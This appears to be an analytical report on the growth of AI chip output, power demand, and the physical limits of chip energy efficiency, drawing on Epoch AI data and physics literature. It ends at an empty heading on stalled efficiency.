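Chip output is growing faster than efficiency. The computing capacity of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while efficiency has grown about 1.4-fold, so each year's chips need roughly 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. Using another number format or group of chips changes the size of this gap, but output still grows faster.

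### New sales, counted in one format

Growth in chip output has slowed since the first wave of H100s. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Its older estimate of 3.3-fold a year is higher because it starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but this apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

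The 2.5 is based on Epoch AI's measure of sales in dense 8-bit operations, whereas the 1.4 comes from 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's sales estimates also give the number, speed and rated power of each type of chip, so the same calculation can be done entirely in 8 bits. The table adds up the estimates for the first three quarters of 2024 and of 2025, leaving out Amazon's oldest AI chips, for which Epoch AI lists no power.

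| Chips sold, January to September | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, millions | 5.2 | 7.8 | 1.50× |
| Computing per chip, H100-equivalents | 0.62 | 1.25 | 2.00× |
| Total computing, million H100-equivalents | 3.3 | 9.8 | 2.99× |
| Rated watts per chip | 514 | 711 | 1.38× |
| Total rated power, gigawatts | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.07× |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,214 | 1,751 | 1.44× |

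Efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic therefore rose 1.44-fold a year, close to the 16-bit figure. Dividing 2.5 by 1.44 gives power growth of about 1.7-fold a year. NVIDIA's chips improved more slowly in FP8, by 28 to 36% a year from the H100 to Rubin, and at that pace power would grow 1.8- to 2.0-fold a year.

The number of chips Epoch AI reports for each type could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Such an error changes computing and power by the same proportion, so much of it cancels out of the efficiency figure, but not out of the growth in output. Epoch AI is most confident about NVIDIA's sales and least confident about Amazon's.

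Part of the 1.44-fold rise in efficiency came from falling sales of the H20 rather than from better engineering. The H20 is a chip with reduced computing speed that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, and it does about a quarter as much 8-bit computing per rated watt as an H100. Its sales fell from 274,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 17,000 a year later. Excluding the H20, efficiency rose 1.39-fold.

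Efficiency probably rose more slowly after September 2025 because the B300 was replacing the B200. In Epoch AI's data, the two chips have the same 8-bit speed, but the B300 draws 1,400 watts and the B200 draws 1,200. The 1.7-fold estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the year before Rubin.

Rubin will make growth in H100-equivalents harder to interpret. Replacing a B300 with a Rubin provides 3.5 times as much 8-bit computing but only 1.6 times as much 16-bit computing, and requires 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power. If sales measured in 8-bit operations jump in 2027, much of the jump will come from the design of Rubin's 8-bit circuits, and power demand won't rise as much.

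### The installed stock and the 30-gigawatt estimate

The stock of installed chips is growing faster than yearly sales because it is still catching up with the 2023 surge in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Adding up the same sales data from 2022 onwards, assuming no chips were retired, gives a stock whose computing capacity grew 3.4-fold between September 2024 and September 2025. Its rated power grew 2.7-fold, from 4.1 to 11.0 gigawatts. This implies that the stock's average efficiency rose only 1.27-fold, because the stock still includes older chips.

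Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts, based on chips sold through 2025. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, added up the results, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to account for facility overhead. Complete figures for the last quarter were not yet available, so it extrapolated the sales of NVIDIA, Google and AMD from their average growth since early 2024.

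The sales table supports a figure of about that size. The 11.0 gigawatts of chips sold by September 2025 correspond to 27 gigawatts of facility power. If fourth-quarter sales only matched third-quarter sales, the year-end total would be 33 gigawatts, or 26 with an overhead factor of two.

Thirty gigawatts is the power needed to run every chip at full load, so actual consumption is lower. The total includes chips that buyers had received but not yet installed. It omits chips from smaller manufacturers such as Cerebras and Intel, though Epoch AI doesn't expect that including them would change the result much. The same method gives about 13.5 gigawatts for the end of 2024, so the power capacity that AI chips require more than doubled in a year.

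### Supercomputers and the largest data centers

The performance of leading AI supercomputers also grew faster than efficiency, rising 2.5-fold a year in Pilz and colleagues' data.

Single data centers have grown faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency growth of about 1.4-fold a year.

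| Series | Period | Computing, growth per year | Power, growth per year | Implied efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | January–September 2024 to 2025 | 3.0× | 2.1× | 1.44× |
| Installed stock | September 2024 to 2025 | 3.4× | 2.7× | 1.27× |
| Leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.25× |
| Largest data center | Since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× |

Dividing the published growth rates for supercomputers gives a different figure from the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues report because each rate was estimated separately.

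The match between the largest data centers and the sales data is weaker evidence than it looks. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculates computing capacity from that power and the efficiency of the chips the owner usually buys. The 1.4 therefore partly reflects the efficiency Epoch AI assumed. The growth rate is also based on only ten data points, from five sites that have held the record. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates in its data within the likely errors, its estimates of computing growth ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year.

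The data center with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put a campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. But Epoch AI's projections for mid-2026 showed more computing capacity at Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, than at New Carlisle, with 0.8 million.

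Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Sites in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Louisiana should then reach more than three times Colossus 2's computing capacity within a few months. A pause in growth at the largest site is weak evidence about total capacity, since owners can keep adding chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's dataset covers only about a quarter of the world's AI computing.

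### How much of the growth is extra silicon

Manufacturing has grown faster than the number of chips because NVIDIA now puts two large processors in each package. The next table counts each B200 or B300 as two processors and each older NVIDIA chip as one. The processors are all similar in size, so their number is a rough measure of the wafers used.

| NVIDIA chips sold, January to September | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
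|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, millions | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.25× |
| Processors, millions | 2.6 | 5.3 | 2.03× |
| Computing per processor, H100-equivalents | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.41× |
| Total computing, million H100-equivalents | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.86× |
| Rated watts per processor | 627 | 621 | 0.99× |
| Total rated power, gigawatts | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.01× |

NVIDIA sold twice as many processors, and together they needed twice as much power. Each one did 1.41 times as much computing on almost the same number of watts, so the gain in efficiency made the processors faster rather than reducing the power they needed.

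Rubin could make power demand grow faster than silicon output, because each of its processors needs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power as one in the B300.

In data through April 2025, Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train leading models rose mainly because developers used more GPUs, while watts per GPU rose only a few percent a year. Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 19 megawatts, and training Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 110. Computation rose 17-fold between the two models, while power rose about sixfold. Computation grew faster than power because of some combination of more efficient chips, longer training and better use of the hardware.

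Google's recent growth has also come mainly from producing more chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, roughly 800,000 chips. The combined computing capacity of these shipments doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as fast. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but it shows how quickly output can rise when a supplier has the parts.

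### What limits chip output

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in 2025. Packaging joins processors and memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring, and it needs its own factories. Making more wafers alone would have produced extra processors without the packaging and memory they needed.

A shortage of memory affects the number of chips in a simple way:

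growth in number of chips = growth in memory output ÷ growth in memory per chip

The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200. If memory makers double their output while every buyer moves from the B200 to the B300, the number of chips can grow only 1.33-fold. The extra memory makes each chip more useful for inference, but total FLOP/s grows more slowly than memory output. Power demand also grows more slowly, unless each chip draws more power.

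Wafers become a tighter constraint as more accelerators move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes 55,000 wafers, so an extra 20 gigawatts of chips a year would take 1.1 million, or about 92,000 a month. Patel also says NVIDIA reserved capacity at TSMC early and Google is now short of it. The split of wafers between the two companies may affect NVIDIA's sales more than total accelerator output, because Google's wafers also become accelerators.

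Patel expects ASML's lithography machines to be the main constraint by 2030. Chipmakers could respond to a packaging shortage by building more plants, but only ASML supplies these machines. Patel's count of the machines implies a ceiling of 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

The recent trend would pass that ceiling before the end of the decade. The table starts from the 7.7 gigawatts of chips sold in 2025, assuming that sales in the last quarter matched those in the third, and applies an overhead of 2.5. Power in the table then grows 1.74-fold a year. Based on Epoch AI's price estimates, chips cost about $24 per rated watt in the third quarter of 2025, down from $27 a year earlier. The last column holds the price at $24.

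| Year | Power needed by that year's chips, gigawatts | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 19 | $190 billion |
| 2026 | 33 | $320 billion |
| 2027 | 58 | $560 billion |
| 2028 | 101 | $980 billion |
| 2029 | 176 | $1.7 trillion |
| 2030 | 306 | $3.0 trillion |

By 2030, the new chips would need 50% more power than all the chips that the full set of lithography machines could make. If AI chips got only half of the machines' time, output would reach the machines' limit in about 2028. Money could run short at around the same time. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that speeding up the growth of computing would require dramatic economic changes.

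Power demand is therefore very unlikely to keep growing 1.7-fold a year until 2030. It could do so for another year or two, which is when a power shortage is most likely to develop.

### Forecasts to 2030

Published forecasts of power demand assume much slower growth. *Scaling Intelligence*, an August 2025 white paper by the power-industry research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, estimated that AI in the United States had about 5 gigawatts of power capacity. According to Modern Power Systems, the paper expected more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, with over 4 gigawatts for training a single model. A tenfold rise in five years is growth of 58% a year.

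By July 2026, the numbers had doubled. Ostrovsky wrote that if the trend continues, US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, and one training run could need 10 gigawatts.

EPRI's starting point now looks too low. The chips sold by mid-2025 required about 22 gigawatts of facility power. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States. If power divides the same way, the US share was about 16 gigawatts, three times EPRI's figure. Uninstalled chips and chips running below full power could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

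The 100-gigawatt forecast is also conservative. If 72% of the 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 was in the United States, the country had about 22 gigawatts. Reaching 100 in five years would require growth of only 35% a year, but Ostrovsky also writes that data centers' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. At that pace, the United States would pass 100 gigawatts in early 2028.

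Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on efficiency. The next table assumes that EPRI's forecast rise from 5 to 50 gigawatts is based on efficiency growing 1.4-fold a year across all running chips, which would mean computing grows 2.2-fold a year. The middle column holds that growth in computing fixed and varies efficiency growth, while the right-hand column holds the rise to 50 gigawatts fixed instead.

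| Efficiency growth per year | Power in 2030 if computing grows 2.2-fold a year | Computing in 2030, relative to 2025, on 50 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 108 GW | 25× |
| 1.3× | 72 GW | 37× |
| 1.4× | 50 GW | 54× |
| 1.5× | 35 GW | 76× |
| 1.6× | 26 GW | 105× |

Slightly better efficiency saves tens of gigawatts if the demand for computing is fixed. But if the number of wafers is fixed and designers use the better efficiency to make chips faster, as NVIDIA did between 2024 and 2025, power stays near 50 gigawatts in every row and only the amount of computing changes. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide as long as factories sell everything they can make.

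### Will power or chips run short?

For power to keep up with chip output, data centers' annual additions of capacity have to grow 1.7- to 2-fold a year. Some of the largest buyers expect power to fall short. Meta calls power its tighter constraint, and Google's engineers say that electricity for new data centers has become hard to secure. Epoch AI also called power "a key constraint" when it introduced its database of large data centers.

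The best argument for this view is how much power AI would soon need. AI's power use could easily double each year when it was very small. If the recent trend continues, the chips sold in 2027 and 2028 alone will need about 160 gigawatts, more than the 120 gigawatts that all US industry used on average in 2025. US electricity generation has barely grown for decades.

Patel disagrees and says that power in the United States "will not be a problem". In December 2025, Epoch AI researchers Ho, Edelman, You and Denain also argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

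Part of their case is that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of renting AI computing by only 5 to 7%. Companies can also commit to power long before they have the chips. Patel says that part of Google's planned $180 billion of capital spending in 2026 is for deposits on turbines it will receive in 2028 and 2029.

Ostrovsky adds that buyers can get power quickly if they accept gas turbines. The company behind Colossus 1 built a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days. The existing grid could also support another 76 gigawatts if data centers partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%. That would cover a little more than two years of US growth at the trend above, though Ostrovsky cautions that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

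The cost argument is good evidence that buyers will order more power, but weaker evidence that they will get it on time, because turbine makers and grid operators can also have queues. Flexible demand would help mainly by giving them a couple of extra years.

Current construction figures can't show whether chips or power are the limit. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States in 2026. The chip trend implies 19 to 24 gigawatts, depending on the overhead, if the United States again takes 72%. The two figures match, but they would match whether chips or power arrived last, because a data center comes online only when it has both.

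Evidence of unused chips or unused power would be more useful. The data center delays that Patel reports probably leave some chips unused. Patel also says that most of the computing capacity coming online has already been sold. Ready-to-use computing capacity is clearly scarce, but the evidence that chips are the main cause is only moderately good for 2025, when packaging and memory were in short supply, and weaker for 2026.

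If lithography or money slows the growth of chip output later in the decade, the power that new chips need will also grow more slowly. Power supply could then catch up, even if it had been the limit for a time.

### Rebound in demand

Efficiency gains often save less energy than engineers expect, because people use more of whatever becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Ostrovsky sees it in AI, where better hardware and software have made a given level of capability much cheaper, but larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings.

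The size of the effect depends on how much the price falls and how strongly demand responds. Suppose that efficiency rises 1.4-fold, the price of computing falls by a factor r, and demand responds with an elasticity ε, so that a 1% fall in price raises demand by about ε percent. Then

change in power = r^ε ÷ 1.4

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so r depends mainly on how chip designers use the efficiency gain. If a new chip has the same speed and draws less power, the price of computing falls by at most 2% and r is about 1.02. If the chip is instead 1.4 times as fast at the same price and power, r is 1.4. The table uses an illustrative elasticity of 1.5.

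| Situation | Lower-power chips: computing | Lower-power chips: power | Faster chips: computing | Faster chips: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power both plentiful | 1.03× | 0.74× | 1.66× | 1.18× |
| Chip output sold out | 1.00× | 0.71× | 1.40× | 1.00× |
| Power short, chips plentiful | 1.40× | 1.00× | 1.40× | 1.00× |

Rebound can raise total power use only in the first row, and only with faster chips. In that case, customers buy 1.66 times as much computing, so they need more chips as well as faster ones.

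When a year's chip output is sold out, a lower cost of computing can't increase the number of chips made that year. Buyers who want more computing bid up its price, and the gain goes to whoever already owns chips or has contracts for them. Adding a rebound in demand to a short-term forecast that already starts from factory output would therefore count the same power twice.

Over several years, rebound helps explain why chip output grows at all, because high prices for computing give companies a reason to pay for new factories, which take two to three years to build. Rising demand also requires more power. In March 2026, for example, Patel estimated that if Anthropic added $60 billion of revenue over ten months, it would need about $40 billion of computing, or four gigawatts, to serve its customers.

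The evidence suggests that cheaper computing caused this demand, but it doesn't isolate the effect of price. Patel says GPT-5.4 is much cheaper to run than GPT-4 and estimates its potential market at more than $100 billion, versus tens of billions at most for GPT-4. But GPT-5.4 is also a far better model. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, and most people use it for free, so a lower price can't have attracted them directly.

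Even when chip factories are sold out, the rebound effect can raise power use by giving owners a reason to keep older chips running. Each H100 still running alongside newer chips after five years adds about 1.4 kilowatts of facility power, which a forecast that assumes chips are retired at five years would leave out.

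## How much further efficiency can rise

Conventional silicon chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100 before reaching physical limits, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). At the recent pace, that would take about 15 years. But most of the gain would require much lower voltages, and chipmakers largely stopped lowering voltage in the early 2000s.

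### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, sets a minimum energy for losing information. Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0 whatever its value was. There were two possible states before the reset and only one afterward, so the circuit no longer holds any trace of the old value. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the lost information to disappear without a cost. The circuit has to release heat of at least

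energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, derives the principle from standard statistical physics and reviews experiments that confirm it.

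Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures per 8-bit operation, since two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times Forethought's figure for today's efficiency.

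### Why reliable switching costs more

Transistors can't work reliably that close to the limit. A switch holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random heat motion occasionally carries it over. The probability of such an error falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so keeping it down to p requires a barrier of at least kT × ln(1/p). *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* explains that a switch operated in the ordinary way loses at least that much energy each time it switches.

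With an error probability of p = ½, the formula gives Landauer's limit of kT ln 2, but chips need a far lower error rate. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock ticks per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch during each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second.

| Chance of error per switch | Errors in one H100 | Minimum energy, relative to Landauer's limit |
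|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 15 million billion a second | 10× |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 15,000 a second | 50× |
| 10⁻²⁷ | One every two years | 90× |
| 10⁻³⁰ | One every 2,000 years | 100× |

Some estimates of the minimum switching energy are higher. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the minimum for a practical switch at about twice kT × ln(1/p), where kT is the thermal energy and p is the probability of an error. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) use 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (0.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*. They add that neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips that run them could use less energy per switch.

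The extra energy use comes from the way chips switch, and physics doesn't strictly require it. A switch that follows a slow and very precise sequence of steps can approach kT ln 2 without errors. For this reason, *The brain is not close to thermodynamic limits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions a claim that reliable erasure has to use about 50 times more energy.

### The limit for conventional silicon

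Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest energy at which a conventional chip could do one 4-bit operation. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per unit length × wire length × wires × voltage²)

| Input | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, attojoules | 0.03 | 1 | 33 |
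| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Wire capacitance, picofarads per centimeter | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Average wire length, nanometers | 12.5 | 190 | 15 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 (36 when squared) |

The energy per switch is roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, to allow for reliability. The estimate of the number of switches per operation starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. The low estimate of 30 assumes that a tenth of them switch, and the high estimate of 3,000 assumes that all of them switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten. Ho and colleagues find a similar overhead in the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it does per clock tick. Even if only a third of them serve FP16, that is about ten times what a 16-bit multiplier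 should need.

Transistor switching alone would allow 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. For the wires, the published range is 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but the inputs in the table give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. This error probably doesn't affect the combined estimate, which is calculated directly from the inputs.

At the rate typical of older flat transistors, leakage from 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts. Ho and colleagues calculate that FinFETs, whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, could cut this to about 0.01 watts, but they caution that leakage is negligible only if the supply voltage stays high enough.

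Ho and colleagues combined the two energy estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from all the ranges. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, and they summarize the range as room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

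The number of switches per operation affects the result most, because it has the widest range and multiplies the energy used by both switches and wires, since each switch is assumed to charge at least one wire. With the other inputs unchanged, going from the middle of the range to 30 switches would raise the gain from 200-fold to about 2,000-fold, while going to 3,000 would cut it to about 20-fold. The lower end of the range looks too optimistic for AI because it covers only a 4-bit integer multiplier, and AI chips also have to add the products, usually in 32-bit arithmetic.

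The estimate also leaves out memory. Ho and colleagues put the energy of reading from DRAM at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 picojoules for a 4-bit number. At 0.2 femtojoules per operation, that is enough energy for more than 90,000 operations. A chip near the limit would therefore have to use each number it fetched tens of thousands of times to keep memory from consuming most of its energy.

### Headroom measured from Rubin

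The 200-fold figure is the ratio of the limit to the H100's dense FP16 efficiency, 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Ho and colleagues convert the 4-bit limit to 16 bits by dividing it by 16, because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. The result, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

Rubin does FP4 arithmetic, so its headroom can be calculated without that conversion. NVIDIA rates it at 35 petaFLOP/s (35,000 trillion operations per second) for FP4 training and 50 for FP4 inference when zeros are skipped. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, think the higher figure may be "purely marketing", so 35 is the better basis. They also report that Rubin's two power ratings are settings of the same chip.

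| Rubin's rated speed | Remaining gain at 2,300 W | Remaining gain at 1,800 W, if speed is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 35 petaFLOP/s, FP4 without skipping | 309× | 242× |
| 50 petaFLOP/s, FP4 with zeros skipped | 216× | 169× |
| 4 petaFLOP/s, FP16 | 169× | 132× |

The 1,800-watt column understates the headroom because the chip runs somewhat slower at that setting. Rubin appears to have more room to improve in FP4 than the H100 had in FP16, because the square rule predicts a 16-fold gain from using a quarter as many bits, while Rubin is only 8.75 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16.

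*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic estimate, putting the practical floor for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation. Rubin is already rated below that in FP4, at 66 femtojoules. In FP16 it uses 575 femtojoules, so a floor of 100 would leave less than a sixfold gain for 16-bit work.

### The gain depends on voltage

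Today's transistors use far more energy than Ho and colleagues assume for future ones in their 2023 estimate, which is at most 1 attojoule per switch. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate that a current nanosheet transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch.

Much of that reduction would have to come from lower voltage. The table below applies the C × V² formula to 300 switches and 300 wires per operation. It uses Mamaluy and colleagues' gate capacitance of 64 attofarads, today's wire capacitance and the longest wires in the 2023 estimate.

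| Supply voltage | Femtojoules per FP4 operation | Gain over Rubin's dense FP4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 | 4× |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 9× |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 54× |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 215× |

With today's capacitances, a 200-fold efficiency gain would require a supply voltage of about 0.1 volts. Ho and colleagues cite one study that found total energy is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because leakage dominates below that, and another that argued for at least 0.5 volts in practice. Smaller transistors and shorter wires would help at any voltage, but in the industry roadmap they cite, gate spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037.

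NVIDIA's small test chip supports the mid-range figures in the table. Running at 0.46 volts and skipping zeros, it was about six times as efficient as Rubin's dense rating. But chips run slowly at such a low voltage, so an operator would need more silicon to do the same work. The 200-fold figure is therefore better read as an estimate of what physics allows than as a forecast.

### How many years of progress remain

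A 200-fold gain in efficiency takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 doublings, or about 15 years if efficiency doubles every two years and about 23 if it doubles every three. The last column uses a gain of 10% a year, roughly what manufacturing improvements alone provide.

| Remaining gain | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years | Growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× (0.5 volts) | 6 years | 9 years | 23 years |
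| 50× | 11 years | 17 years | 41 years |
| 200× | 15 years | 23 years | 56 years |
| 309× (Rubin, dense FP4) | 17 years | 25 years | 60 years |
| 1,000× | 20 years | 30 years | 72 years |

If efficiency doubles every two or three years, a 200-fold gain over the H100, released in 2022, would be complete in 2037 or 2045. The 309-fold gain, starting from Rubin in 2026, would last until about 2043 or 2051. Even a large error in the estimate of the remaining gain would move these dates by only a few years, because each extra doubling adds two or three. The pace of improvement affects the dates more, and it would probably slow before efficiency reached the limit, as further savings became harder to find.

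The US Department of Energy has set more ambitious targets. Mamaluy and colleagues cite a roadmap that aims to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient within a decade and 1,000 times as efficient within two. The first target requires efficiency to grow 58% a year. The second requires an average of 41% a year, about the same as the past trend for leading AI chips.

### Reversible logic

The 2023 limit applies to digital chips that represent bits as electric charge and turn that charge's energy into heat whenever they switch. Reversible logic avoids much of this heat. It keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it erases little or nothing. It also changes voltages gradually, which engineers call adiabatic switching, so most of the energy can flow back to the power supply.

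The disadvantage of reversible computing is that chips must run slowly to save energy. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Twice as many chips can then do the original work on half the power, and four times as many can do twice the work on the original power. In general, if the clock is slowed to keep total power fixed, n times as many chips do √n times as much computing, which is a poor use of chips while they are scarce. Each added chip would also need its own server and network equipment, whose power use doesn't fall with the clock speed.

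In an August 2025 test, Vaire's Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, about what one full shrink of the transistors brings at a fixed voltage. Before the test, Clarke had reported a simulated energy recovery of 50% in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. Ice River uses an old 22-nanometer process, and its logic consists of simple shift registers and adders. FirstPrinciples reports a theoretical gain of 4,000-fold, far beyond what any chip has shown, and says Vaire plans a competitive chip for 2027 or 2028.

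Models of other designs also predict larger energy savings than Ice River achieved. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulates small circuits and finds three kinds of loss that gradual switching doesn't remove, including one that grows with the complexity of the logic. Full reversibility also requires extra circuitry to carry intermediate results and later undo them. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a design tool that compares this overhead with the energy recovered, because some circuits may not recover enough to justify it.

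### Analog, in-memory and optical computing

A digital multiplication takes thousands of switching events. Analog circuits can do it with a few transfers of charge, using the amount of charge to represent a number. Computing inside memory also saves energy, by doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored so that the chip doesn't have to fetch them. Many designs combine the two.

Mamaluy and colleagues expect one analog scheme, with two transistors and a capacitor per multiplier, to use between 1 and 100 femtojoules per operation. They compare this with 100 to 5,000 femtojoules for the logic of a digital multiplication and addition. But their analog figure covers only the device, and the transistors would need to be redesigned to respond more evenly and hold charge longer. Rubin's rated 66 femtojoules is already within the analog range and includes memory power, although this rating is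 for 4-bit numbers at full speed. To improve much on Rubin, an analog accelerator would have to stay well below 66 femtojoules after adding memory, wiring and conversion to and from digital numbers.

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, such as staying idle until a signal arrives. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that those made from ordinary digital circuits have the same device limits as other chips, so their savings come from skipping work and moving less data. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as today's digital AI hardware, which suggests that large savings may be possible. However, comparing neurons with floating-point operations involves a lot of guesswork.

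Light can replace electrical signals between chips, which saves the energy of charging long wires. Commercial hardware already does this. Chu and colleagues describe an NVIDIA network switch, Spectrum-6, with 32 optical engines in the same package as the switch chip. Such links reduce the energy used for communication but not for arithmetic. Optical multiplication could reduce the energy used for arithmetic, but converting between light and electronic data also takes energy, so its efficiency can't be judged from the energy of the light alone.

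### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a single memory bit that, at −269°C, switches using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a larger circuit, a superconducting 8-bit adder from 2019, that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times Landauer's limit.

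Cooling offsets much of the saving. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so it is about 72 times lower at −269°C than at 27°C. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. With the original joule, the total is 72, which cancels the advantage. If the memory bit's factor of five refers to the limit at its own temperature, the bit would use at least five times the room-temperature limit once cooling is included. That would still be far better than today's transistors, but real refrigerators need more energy than perfect ones, and a working computer needs much more than one bit.

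### Stacked transistors

Stacking transistors on top of each other fits more of them into the same area and can shorten the wires between them. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's stacked design has nearly twice the density of its 2-nanometer chip from 2021 and is up to 70% more energy-efficient. A 1.7-fold gain over five years is about 11% a year, in line with ordinary manufacturing progress. IBM expects the technology to take at least five years to reach the market. Stacking can bring chips closer to the 2023 limit but not past it, because the transistors are still conventional digital ones.

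### From a device to a whole system

None of these results comes from a complete AI system.

| Approach | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible logic | 30% less energy | Measured on a simple test chip |
| Reversible logic | 29/30 of energy recycled | A modeled circuit |
| Analog multiplication | 1–100 femtojoules per operation | An estimate for single devices |
| Superconducting memory | 5 times the physical minimum | One bit, without cooling |
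| Superconducting adder | 35 times Landauer's limit | An 8-bit circuit, without cooling |
| Stacked transistors | Up to 70% more efficient | A chip technology, not an accelerator |

Cutting the power that accelerators use could raise a data center's efficiency at most 2.3-fold, based on Epoch AI's overhead factors. Even if the accelerators used no power, the rest of the servers, the network and their cooling would still need about 43% as much power as the whole data center did before. Designers could gain more by making each accelerator faster at the same power, so that every server supported more computing, but the memory and network would then have to keep up with the faster chips.

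### If efficiency stops rising

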